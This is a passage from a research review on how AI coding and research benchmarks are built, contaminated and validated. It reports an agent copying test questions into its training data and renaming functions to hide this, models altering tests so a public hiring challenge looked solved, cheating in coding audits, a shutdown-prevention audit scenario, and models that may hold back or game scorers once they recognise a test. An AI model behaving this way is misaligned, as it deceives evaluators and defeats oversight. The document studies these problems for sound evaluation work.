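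An empty folder also doesn't keep out the test itself. The agents were improving scores on well-known public tests, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter listing more than 70 HumanEval function names to remove those problems from its training data. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 instead copied test questions into its training data, and in one case it changed the function names to hide this. An automated judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for contamination. The agents could look the questions up, so it's unclear how many they knew from memory.

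Scores have risen quickly. In the original study, the best agent averaged 23.2% across four base models, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of those base models, Qwen3-4B, where the developers' version scores 44.8%. Some of the improvement could come from practice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks in bulk for training agents. A model trained on them would have practised this kind of work without having seen the test.

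*InferenceBench* (2026) shows more clearly what agents do with remembered recipes. The agent has two hours and one H100 to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible. It gets no starting code and may use any software or write its own. In 169 of 180 runs, the agent submitted a server built on vLLM, a popular public program for this job. In the median run, it tried only one combination of non-default settings.

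The agents knew about many other options. They mentioned quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save time and memory, in nearly all runs, and speculation, in which the server drafts several words ahead and then checks them, in 84%. But they rarely tested such ideas properly. The best agent made the model 8.1 times as fast as a simple baseline, compared with 4.1 times for vLLM's default settings and 11.5 times for an ordinary search program that spent two hours trying vLLM settings.

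Remembering vLLM therefore got agents most of the way to a working server, but they had to find the best settings by running experiments on the machine. Some of the shortfall came from unreliability, because a run that ended with a broken or disqualified server counted as no speedup. Taking the best working server that any agent found at any point, separately for each of the four kinds of workload, gave a combined speedup of 12.3 times. A test like this can use entirely public materials and still reward more than memory, as long as the score keeps rising well past what the standard recipe achieves.

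The standard recipe also fails more often in unusual cases. GPT-5.4 passed the checks in 5 of 12 runs with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model that sends each word through only some of its parts, and in 10 of 12 with the ordinary model used in the main study.

### When a model writes the code

Test-builders increasingly have language models write the tasks. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used three agents, all running Claude Opus 5, to turn research papers into tasks. An author agent writes the instructions, a simple starting program, the code that generates the data, and the scorer. A reproducer agent gets the paper and whatever the test-taker will see, and writes its own version of the paper's method. The task fails unless that version, which sets the baseline, beats the starting program. A reviewer agent checks each stage and sends faulty work back.

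The AI system being tested sees neither the paper nor the reproduced method. All the papers are from 2026, so they are not in the training data of older models. The main run produced 180 tasks in 18 fields, but only six of the tasks are in machine learning, so the results are mostly about other sciences.

One task is to estimate the state of a weather system from a few simulations and noisy measurements of half of its variables. The starting program has an average error of 1.786, the reproduced method 1.390, and an idealised target 1.156. Scores run from 0 at the starting program to 1 at the target, so the reproduced method gets

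(1.786 − 1.390) / (1.786 − 1.156) ≈ 0.63.

Nobody had published this code, but an agent that knows the field has a good idea of where to begin. The starting program uses only a few simulations to estimate how the variables move together, so its estimates are noisy, and forecasters have standard ways to correct for the noise.

A task that one well-known idea can exhaust offers little protection against a model that has read about the idea. Expert ratings give some indication of how common such tasks are. Wang and colleagues asked outside experts to rate 90 of the tasks from 1 to 5, and one of the lowest ratings, 3.09, was for whether a task would still offer room for progress after a single good idea. Three AI judges gave the same tasks 3.98 on this question, but the comparison is imperfect because some experts had also seen how well agents did.

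Code written by a model may also favour other models that share its habits, as in Tran and colleagues' machine-written tasks. Hume's transposition problem could have had the same bias, since Claude both wrote its code and solved it.

Wang and colleagues have the only direct evidence on whether models do better on tasks they built themselves, and it is limited. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on tasks it had built, with a median of 0.80 after three sessions, against 0.76 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol build 30 more tasks, and the four models they tested finished in the same order. If models had a large advantage on their own tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol should have come first on the second set. A small advantage could easily go unnoticed with 30 tasks, especially as these came from different papers.

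The comparison also can't detect an advantage that all models share. If they all write code in much the same style because they learned from the same public projects, every solver would benefit no matter which model built the task. Checking for that would require people to write some of the tasks and compare the scores, which nobody has done.

### After the code is published

Code written from scratch stays new only until someone publishes it. After Opus 4.5 had made the original hiring test useless for timed interviews, Hume released it in January 2026 as an open challenge, using the second version's instruction set. The simulator and starting program are now on GitHub, and solutions appeared quickly.

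In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes using AI chatbots to reach 1,474 cycles, despite not understanding the problem at first. That beats the 1,487 cycles Anthropic had set as the threshold for impressing its recruiters. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro published code and an account of how Gemini 3 Pro got to 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard. Any model trained on this material could know the chip, the starting program and several good solutions, so a high score from it would be much weaker evidence of ability than Opus 4.5's was.

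Dmytro's result also gives evidence about the model's ability. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro before the test became public, so the model hadn't seen the test unless an earlier candidate's copy had leaked. Gemini still matched what Claude Opus 4 had managed after many hours. It then stalled, and 30 more rounds over two hours barely helped.

Publication also made cheating easier. Anthropic warns in the instructions that every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. To guard against this, Paradigm runs a submission only to produce the chip's instructions, then scores those on its own trusted simulator.

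A bespoke test can become too easy over time, as happened with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering environments that experts designed by hand in 2024. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes them in its wider set of tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* presents results from METR's published logs, counting each attempt as a success or a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, succeeded in 8–9% of its attempts, depending on the version. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model.

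These scores alone can't show whether the models became more capable or had seen the tasks. The tasks are two years old, and Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset includes their full instructions, so newer models have had more chances to see them. But exposure doesn't explain the pattern across developers very well. The success rate of OpenAI's models fell as their training data became more recent, from 38% of attempts for GPT-5 to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its results on the same day as Opus 4.6, so the two models probably had similar opportunities to learn about the tasks.

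METR normally makes six attempts at each task, or about 40 per model here, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 7 points. The decline among OpenAI's models could therefore be chance, but the gap between 25% and 97% is too large for that. Opus 4.6 might have memorised more of whatever it saw, but differences in ability seem a likelier explanation.

Results on the rest of METR's tasks support the same conclusion. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the expanded set was nearly saturated by then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that some of the tasks are private and that METR runs them only through providers that keep no data. Models that do well on unpublished tasks must owe much of their progress to ability. But the set also contains the seven RE-Bench tasks, so the overall result doesn't show how much exposure contributed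 to performance on those.

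## What do small, purpose-built codebases fail to test?

A purpose-built codebase can be new to every model and still represent research work poorly. Someone writes it in days or weeks to pose one problem, so it lacks the clutter that builds up when several people run experiments in the same code for years. Hume accepted this limitation because he needed a test that Claude couldn't pass. Anyone testing how an agent would do in a research team has to work out which skills the tidy codebase doesn't test, and whether that makes the agent's score too high or too low.

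### What builds up in a working codebase

The table lists seven things that a working research codebase usually has and a small one usually lacks. "Too high" means the score overstates how well the agent would do in a working codebase.

| Missing feature | Skill that goes unmeasured | Likely error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Many files | Finding the relevant code and whatever depends on it | Too high |
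| Layers of configuration | Working out which settings a run really uses | Too high |
| Old experiments | Telling live code from dead code, and learning from past results | Either way |
| Undocumented decisions | Inferring why the code is the way it is | Too high, though a real team could also answer questions |
| Fragile dependencies | Getting old or unfamiliar software to run | Too high |
| Distributed training | Debugging across machines, and judging what will hold at a larger scale | Too high |
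| Slow feedback | Choosing a few experiments well | Too high for agents that succeed by trying many things |

The strongest evidence is that small codebases fail to test navigation. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents mentioned about 50 files per task, roughly 1% of the repository, and opened an average of 6.5 of them. An agent whose early searches miss the right file may therefore never consider it, and a single-file task can't reveal that failure. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), agents' scores fell steadily as questions about code expanded from a single file to the whole repository.

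Agents take about as many turns to write a whole project in *E2E-SWE* as to make a single change to an existing project in DeepSWE. *E2E-SWE* attributes this to DeepSWE's agents having to read someone else's code first. This fits the disguise experiment, where most of the extra actions were exploration.

All of these results come from ordinary software. In this respect, a small bespoke codebase would be a fair substitute for a research repository with a dozen files, but not for a large training library.

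Large repositories also have conventions that a newcomer can break. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined reviewers' comments on agents' proposed changes. The share of comments that name code outside the change rose with repository size, up to the fourth of five size groups. Reviewers may just have more code to mention in a larger project, but the rise remained after an adjustment for names that match by chance. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) also found that passing the hidden tests often isn't enough to get a change accepted. METR adds that better prompting might fix many of these problems, and that human developers normally get feedback and revise, while the agents had one attempt. A newly written codebase has no maintainers and few conventions, so a test on it can't measure how well an agent follows a project's conventions or meets its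 maintainers' standards.

Even a short program can hide a configuration fault. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had submitted to the NanoGPT speedrun by March 2026. One of the four records credited to AI systems came from an agent called Station, which discovered that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, `window_size`. People had missed this for months. The script is too short for its length to explain the oversight, but dozens of people had changed it in quick succession, each trying to save a few seconds. A newly written script has no such history, though its author could plant a similar fault on purpose.

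Old experiments can hurt an agent or help it. Zhao and colleagues measured the harm by making o3-mini build on its own earlier code. Starting from the human script, it recovered about 60% of the first record's speedup. On the second record, it recovered only about 20% when it started from its own code, compared with 60% when it started from the human version. By the third record, building on its own code, it recovered nothing. o3-mini is a 2025 model, but the result shows that a test misses this harm if every task begins from clean code.

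The problem extends beyond one model and beyond training scripts. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) compared code that agents had extended over a series of changes with the histories of 473 human repositories. The agents' code scored about twice the human average for verbosity and erosion (roughly, the decay of the code's structure). It also got worse at least five times as fast per step, although one agent step may contain more work than a typical human commit.

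Records of past experiments can show an agent what has already failed. A bespoke codebase usually lacks these records, so an agent may waste time on ideas that a real team would have ruled out, and its score would then be too low.

Test-builders often remove dependency problems deliberately. Garikaparthi and colleagues install each task's software in advance, because a broken library would otherwise look like a failure of research ability. That is sensible for a test of research ideas, but in a working lab someone has to fix the library. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents now do some of the troubleshooting that its internal support teams used to do.

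Agents can also fail with unfamiliar software even when they have the documentation. One speedrun record depends on FlexAttention, a tool for writing fast attention code, which was released around the time of the models' training cutoffs. Zhao and colleagues put a guide to it in the prompt, with examples. With the guide, o3-mini recovered 6% of the speedup, down from 10% without it, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 7%, down from 9%.

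Zhao and colleagues say their tasks don't cover training on more than one machine, which takes extra debugging. Tests on small codebases also don't show whether a result holds for larger models. METR warns that training the speedrun's small model may look very different from training one with 100 billion parameters or more. Some tricks do carry over. For example, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 have used the Muon optimizer in full-sized models. But an agent gets the same credit for a trick that works only on the small model as for one that carries over.

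When each experiment takes little compute, an agent can do well by trying many variations, so its score is weak evidence of how it would choose if it could run only five experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks using some 14,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 chip-hours per run. No team could afford thousands of full-sized training runs.

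Tests on small public codebases can also underestimate an agent, because the code may be so well tuned that little is left to find. The speedrun's 77 records made training about 31 times faster, and by METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21. Switching to FlexAttention alone gave a 30% gain. An agent that starts from the latest record gets none of those easy gains, while an ordinary research repository may have plenty that nobody has had time to make. A poor result on the speedrun could therefore understate how much the same agent would speed up a neglected project. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* uses a similar contest in training an image classifier, partly because people have optimised it less aggressively.

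### Synthetic and real code compared

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of code. It tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on writing Python classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it. Each model got the skeleton of a class, with its function names and any explanatory comments, and had to fill in the rest in one attempt. The score was the share of tests that the finished class passed, which is more lenient than requiring it to pass every test.

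The models scored 84–89% on 100 classes from ClassEval, a 2023 benchmark of hand-written tasks, but 25–34% on 400 classes from real projects.

Half of the 400 classes came from older projects that the models had probably seen in training, and half from repositories created after March 2025, which they couldn't have seen. Six of the seven models showed no significant difference between the two halves. The seventh, GPT-OSS, apparently did better on the unseen classes, but by a negligible amount. So for this kind of task, real code was much harder than synthetic code, and having seen the project made little or no difference.

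Missing context explains some of the gap between real and synthetic code. One of the real classes works out which part of a website a visitor has asked for. Its skeleton includes a function that should return the site's domain, which the original version does by calling `get_domain()`, defined elsewhere in the project. The model doesn't have access to the rest of the project, so it has to guess, whereas a developer would look it up. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the difficulty of real classes from the effect of removing the surrounding repository.

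They checked several other explanations. The gap was about the same among classes with few links to other code, and adjusting for how thoroughly the tests covered each class barely reduced it. They also point to RepoClassBench, a separate benchmark that gives models repository context and reports 24–34% on Python classes. They treat that result as only suggestive because the tests and task descriptions differ.

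Also, ClassEval has been public since 2023, so the models may well have read its solutions, which would make synthetic code look easier than it is. The check on seen and unseen projects covers only the real classes, so it can't show how much of the 84–89% comes from exposure.

The null result for seen projects also needs careful interpretation. The older classes came from a public collection of separate functions, so a model could have read each function without seeing the whole class. The unseen classes were longer on average (188 lines against 74), although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This should have favoured the older classes, but they had no advantage. That fits the evidence from SWE-bench that familiarity mainly helps an agent navigate a codebase, since a model filling in a single skeleton doesn't need to search a codebase.

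Synthetic tasks can be made harder without becoming more realistic. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ClassEval-Pro*, had a language model merge classes from recent repositories into larger ones, averaging about 117 lines compared with 46 in the original benchmark. The best of five models produced a fully working class 45.6% of the time. In an analysis of 500 failures, 38% were attributed to mistakes in how parts of the class depend on one another, which is also a difficulty in large projects. But one of their examples joins a database query builder to a game player's inventory, a combination that a real project is unlikely to contain. They also discarded any class that needed anything beyond Python's standard library, and other filters removed more, leaving 383 of 1,114, so the real code in the benchmark was code that was already neat.

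### Size and novelty are separate

Whether a codebase is bespoke or public is separate from how large it is, but people often conflate the two because most tests use either small bespoke codebases or large public ones.

| | Small or tidy code | Large and cluttered code |
|---|---|---|
| Models may have read it | NanoGPT speedrun | Django and the other SWE-bench projects |
| Models have not read it | Hume's simulator, before he published it | A company's private training code, or a large bespoke codebase |

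The speedrun is both compact and public, so it has the weaknesses of both kinds of test. Prime Intellect's experiments show how much agents working on it depend on public ideas. They used the contest's optimizer track, which fixes the model and the data and counts the training steps needed to reach the target loss. In the May 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read other people's submissions. Opus reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990, mostly by combining and tuning published methods. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

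Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger follow-up without internet access, in which 18 models made 153 runs of up to eight days each. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best result, by Claude Fable 5, was 2,726 steps, so it closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%.

GPT-5.5 closed only 8% of the gap, stopping at 3,234 steps. In May the same model had reached 2,950 with access to public submissions. That earlier run had other advantages, including far more computing time, human interventions and the results of the competing Claude agent. Even so, the difference of almost 300 steps suggests that access to published ideas helps a great deal.

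Prime Intellect reports that all the winning ingredients resembled published methods, even when the agents had no internet access. As METR points out, starting an agent from the latest record deals with memorised records, but general knowledge of published methods is harder to rule out. METR (2026) also warned in July that public reports of AI contributions to problems like this one are biased towards successes, so Prime Intellect's full set of runs is more useful than a list of records.

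The same experiment shows that a small codebase can be a good test of some skills that researchers need in a repository of any size. Most models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones were better at testing them. The weaker models dropped ideas after a single run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. The stronger ones repeated borderline results, returned to old failures after the training recipe had changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agent that two runs with the same random seed can differ, because the chips' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. The agent discovered this in 42 of about 100 runs.

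Results from a small bespoke codebase or from Django do not necessarily hold for a company's training code, which is both large and new to the model. The bespoke codebase is much smaller, and the model has already seen Django.

A bespoke codebase is artificial because it is small and neat, but its author could make it as large and messy as a real one. That would mean writing many modules, giving them overlapping settings, leaving in abandoned experiments, and making some decisions whose reasons appear only in an old commit message. For the test to be fair, a careful engineer must still be able to work out what the code does.

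Agents could now write much of the code that small, purpose-built codebases lack. The best agents complete about two thirds of the projects in *E2E-SWE*, where the originals have a median of 7,360 lines. But the agents' versions are much smaller, partly because the specifications cover only the functions that the tests check, and a realistic codebase also needs the code that they leave out. *SlopCodeBench* shows that agent-written clutter also differs from human clutter. Agent-written clutter could become more typical of real repositories over time, since 59% of the human repositories with enough history were more eroded after January 2024 than before, but the change so far is small.

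Length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either. In *E2E-SWE*, the amount of code a given model wrote had no strong relationship with whether its project passed. That result concerns code an agent writes, and reading someone else's code may be different, but padding a codebase to 50,000 lines won't necessarily make the task more realistic.

### When the code looks like a test

A model may also infer from tidy code that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied this in audits, which look for bad behaviour. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the setting for the model under study. The auditor normally invents the instructions, tools and code, and a capable model can often tell that they are made up.

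Their measure is the *realism win rate*. A judge model compares the transcripts of an audit and a real coding session and picks which one is real. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it wrongly picks the audit. If the judge picks an audit over 8 of 25 real sessions, the audit's win rate is 32%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

In the main experiment, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug, gave it a test that no honest fix could pass, and told it not to change the tests. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 such audits for each setup. The average win rate was 4.6% with invented materials and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Real prompts and tools without any real code also raised the rate substantially, so the codebases account for only part of the increase.

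The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in them, but the error bars were wide. Kissane and colleagues call this part preliminary, and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a session is or isn't a test.

An implausible scenario can reveal that a task is a test, regardless of the code. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Making the scenario more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%.

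The audits differ from tests of research ability because they measure what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. The study didn't compare scores on the same task in real-looking and artificial code. The judge read finished transcripts, so those judgments don't show whether the agent noticed anything odd while working. Most capability tests also don't try to hide that they are tests. Prime Intellect's agents, for example, received a rulebook that defined what counts as a record, so they didn't need clues from the code to know they were being scored.

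An agent that recognizes it is in a test might look for weaknesses in the scorer, try harder than it would for an ordinary user, or hold back. These behaviors would change the score in different directions, and the audit results don't show which is most common. If the concern is that agents hold back, realistic code helps only if the instructions and scoring are equally convincing.

### Adapted tasks are artificial too

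Taking code from a real project doesn't preserve everything in the table above. Builders choose repositories that install easily and run quickly, so they tend to pick the best-maintained ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues' automated filter rejected any paper whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which excludes most work on large models. The researchers also wrote a clear description of the goal, gave each task one primary score, and provided the agent with a results table with blanks for its method's scores.

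In deletion tasks, the visible gap also shows the agent where to work, and finding that place is often the hardest part of changing an unfamiliar project. A deletion task in a large repository may therefore test navigation little more than a task in a small, purpose-built codebase does.

Tidying a codebase does not remove all the difficulty of a long project. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their GPT-5 agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and stopped making progress after about nine hours of a run that could last up to 24. They blame impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak ideas and trouble running experiments in parallel. These failings depend more on the length of the work than on the size of the code, so a small bespoke task could also expose them if it lasted as long.

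Some machine-learning research is done in a small program, as the work on Muon was. A short, tidy codebase written for the test resembles that research closely, and adding thousands of lines around it would make the test less realistic. But when a test measures whether an agent can change one part of a company's training system without breaking the others, dealing with clutter is much of the task, and a tidied public repository may leave out nearly as much of that clutter as a new codebase does.

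## What does each route cost to build and maintain?

Taking code from a real project saves a test-builder from writing it, and the project may also supply tests, data and a published result. The builder still has to turn these into a task with a fair score. Few builders publish their hours or budgets, so comparing costs depends mostly on their descriptions of the work. Those descriptions suggest that checking a task takes more labour than obtaining its code on either route.

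### The work, step by step

| Step | Adapted repository | Bespoke codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Search many projects for a suitable one and check that its licence allows reuse | Design a problem that needs the right skills and leaves room to improve |
| Getting the code to run | Install old software, find undocumented dependencies, fix the versions | Write the program, with as few dependencies as possible |
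| Data | Find the original data and check that others may still use it | Generate or choose data and look for unintended shortcuts |
| Known good answer | Reproduce the published result | Write a reference solution and estimate how much better one could be |
| Scoring | Check the project's own tests, or replace them | Write the scorer |
| Preventing lookup | Remove the method, its traces and the version history | Nothing to remove until publication |
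| Trials | Run agents and read their failures | The same, and have people attempt the task |

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptation work in the most detail. Each of its 104 tasks gives an agent an empty folder and a written specification of a real Python library, and the library's own tests score the result. The agent never sees the original code, but people had to get that code working to check that the tests were sound. They installed each project in a clean environment, including packages missing from its documentation, and ran every test. When tests failed, they looked for a wrong Python version, a clash between dependencies or a missing system package. They dropped any project they couldn't repair.

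The next step was to write the specification, which averages about 18,800 tokens. A program listed every class, function and constant in the project, and a person described each one. Python experts compared the descriptions with the code. Agents then tried the tasks, and a senior engineer read the failures to find which ones came from a fault in the description or the environment.

Only seven of the 104 libraries are for machine learning. Research code often has no test suite, so the builder has to check it by reproducing the paper's result, which means training models. Lyu and colleagues supply at least three established methods for each task and evaluate them in at least three settings, which makes at least nine combinations per task and 1,260 across their 140 tasks, not counting repeats with different random seeds. When the original experiment is too large, they shrink it and check that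 the smaller version still ranks the methods in the published order.

Rejected projects take up time too. Moukpe and colleagues looked at about eight candidate papers for every one they kept.

A builder who writes the code avoids most of this, but has to establish that the problem has a solution and what score to aim for, which a published method would already show. Hume could do so because more than 1,000 job candidates took his test. At two to four hours each, they gave him 2,000 to 4,000 hours of human attempts for free. Someone building a test for AI systems would normally have to pay for that.

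### Why a project's own tests are expensive

SWE-bench takes its tests from the code changes that fixed the original bugs, so nobody had to write new ones. Checking them has taken a lot of work. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, because a strong model is more likely to fail a problem with broken tests. The 82 alone are 16% of the full benchmark, which experts had already screened.

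The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test so narrow that it rejects correct solutions for an arbitrary reason. One problem concerns pyreverse, a tool that comes with the code checker pylint and draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make it read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value each variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the problem description never mentions. A solution that puts the same logic somewhere else fails as soon as the tests load.

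Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they check for things the description doesn't request. One example is in the mathematics library sympy, where the function `nthroot_mod` finds roots in modular arithmetic. When computing the fifth roots of 289 modulo 17, it missed zero, which is a root because 17 divides 289. The developers fixed this and two other problems in a single change, and the tests cover all three. The description mentions only the missing zero, so models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

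The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Reviewers could approve such tests because a test that matches the known fix looks reasonable, and its fault may show only when someone solves the problem another way.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had recommended. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The first process found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

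OpenAI traces the problem to the tests' origin. Developers write them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

Machine-learning tasks scored on a measured result avoid some of this, because the scorer doesn't have to depend on how the agent's code is organised. But a scorer that loads a trained model by a layer name that isn't in the instructions is too narrow in the same way as the pylint test.

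### New tests for real projects

*E2E-SWE* combines the two routes. Each of its 186 tasks is modelled on a real project, but Meta's researchers had thirty software engineers write the tests and specification from scratch with a language model. The model wrote most of the text, and the engineers reviewed its drafts, looked for gaps and decided what to include.

The engineers wrote the tests first, consulting the project's own tests only to learn what the project should do and which unusual cases matter. The new tests use the project only as an outside user would, so an agent can organise its code however it likes. The engineers then wrote a specification with what someone would need to pass the tests. Finally, they went through the tests one check at a time. If a check depended on something the specification left open, they either added the requirement to the specification or loosened the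 check.

Several rounds of automated review followed. One AI reviewer saw the tests and the original project, but not the specification, and judged whether the tests covered the main features without depending on how the original was built. Another saw the specification instead of the project, and looked for requirements in the tests that a reader of the specification couldn't have known about. After agents had attempted the task, a reviewer decided whether each failure was due to the agent or the task, and another agent repaired the faulty tasks.

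To measure the remaining task faults, Meta's researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge every failure in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to the task. Thirteen of those would have failed anyway because of the agent's own mistakes. The other 16, or 2.2% of all attempts, would have passed if the task had not been at fault. That is roughly 4% of the failed attempts, based on the four models' average pass rates.

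The 2.2% could be too high or too low. Meta's researchers warn that the judge may wrongly report a requirement as missing when it is spread over several parts of the specification. But the same kind of review had already guided the repairs, so any fault it tends to overlook would have survived both stages. The judge also examined only failures, so the figure doesn't count tests that accept an incomplete project.

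The contrast with *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests how much the new tests matter. Meta's researchers ran the same 13 models on both benchmarks, counting a task as solved only if every test passed. On NL2Repo-Bench, 11 of the 13 solved between 7.7% and 14.4% of the tasks. The table gives the percentages that *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports for three models, including the average share of tests they passed on NL2Repo-Bench.

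| Model | E2E-SWE, every test passed | NL2Repo-Bench, every test passed | NL2Repo-Bench, average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7 | 22.1 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2 | 7.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1 | 12.5 | 45.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came third on E2E-SWE but last on NL2Repo-Bench, where it finished one task behind Gemini 3.6 Flash, the last-place model on E2E-SWE. Harder projects probably don't explain the difference, since the original projects in NL2Repo-Bench are typically much shorter than those in E2E-SWE. Meta's researchers suspect that many NL2Repo-Bench tasks are effectively unsolvable because their requirements are vague or their tests are too strict.

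Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single unfair test can make an honest solution fail. If 1% of tests are unfair and they are spread at random, the chance that a project with 38 tests, the median in E2E-SWE, contains at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%. With 200 tests the chance is 87%.

Partial credit reduces the problem. The averages in the last column separate the models clearly, with Gemini 3.1 Pro further down at 33.4%. These results come from a different harness, but they suggest that a project's own tests can still rank models when one bad test doesn't fail the whole task. Meta's researchers object that a partial score depends on how finely the test-writers happened to divide the behaviour, and that a program missing one essential function may be useless.

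Ding and colleagues also found evidence that hidden details matter. When they let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see the tests, the number of tasks it fully passed rose from 3 to 18. The 15 additional tasks weren't necessarily unfair, because an agent that can see the tests can also find its ordinary mistakes. The model still failed 86 tasks when it could see the tests, so faulty tests can't explain every failure, at least for a 2025 model.

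### Has code become the cheap part?

Hume spent two weeks designing his first hiring test. Claude wrote the code for a later variant, about rearranging data, in under a day, though that doesn't count the work experience that gave Hume the idea. The variant failed because Claude could also solve it.

The best evidence that writing a codebase isn't the main work in building a task comes from tasks that use existing repositories. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 coding tasks that the company Cognition built with the repositories' maintainers. The maintainers already knew the code and had no repository to write, but they spent more than 40 hours on each task. In total, that is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

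Much of that time went on trying to break the scoring. Each maintainer wrote a deliberately wrong or lazy solution to see whether it would pass, and a good but unusual one to see whether it would fail. They also had to write four solutions of different quality and confirm that the scores separated them. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task, and its AI agent looked for further loopholes. FrontierCode's scoring covers style and design as well as correctness, so a task with a simpler score should need less of this checking. Lu and colleagues report that their scoring accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro's.

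Market prices are a rough guide to what such work costs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, at AI companies and at the startups that sell them tasks for training models. They found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that $20,000 was possible but rare. A $2,000 task that took 40 hours to make would pay $50 an hour, so a task made with FrontierCode's level of care probably costs more than the usual range. These prices are for training tasks, which companies buy in large numbers, and a few bad tasks do less harm in training than in a test.

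The same interviews show why a large bespoke codebase might be affordable. Setting up a repository for a coding task is relatively cheap, so many coding environments contain just one task. A working replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. But a single replica can support hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks share a $20,000 codebase, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A builder could spread the cost of a big, cluttered training codebase in the same way, but publishing any one task would expose the code behind all of them.

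AI agents have made code cheaper to write, but they also make it easy to produce bad code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people building replicas all "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they have an AI write it and don't check the result. Their interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking that their tasks were sound.

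Agents can also do some of the checking. OpenAI says they now make it practical to look for faults that were once too expensive to find. But in its audit, the engineers and the agent-based route differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions through. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-based route found them in only 4.1%. Agents also did badly when Garikaparthi and colleagues used them to remove a paper's method from its repository.

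If writing code keeps getting easier, adapting a repository will save less work. The builder still has to deal with the licence, the old software and the traces of the answer, problems that don't arise with new code. The remaining advantage of a real project is mostly its evidence that somebody had this problem and somebody solved it to a known standard, which a model can't generate.

### Keeping a test working

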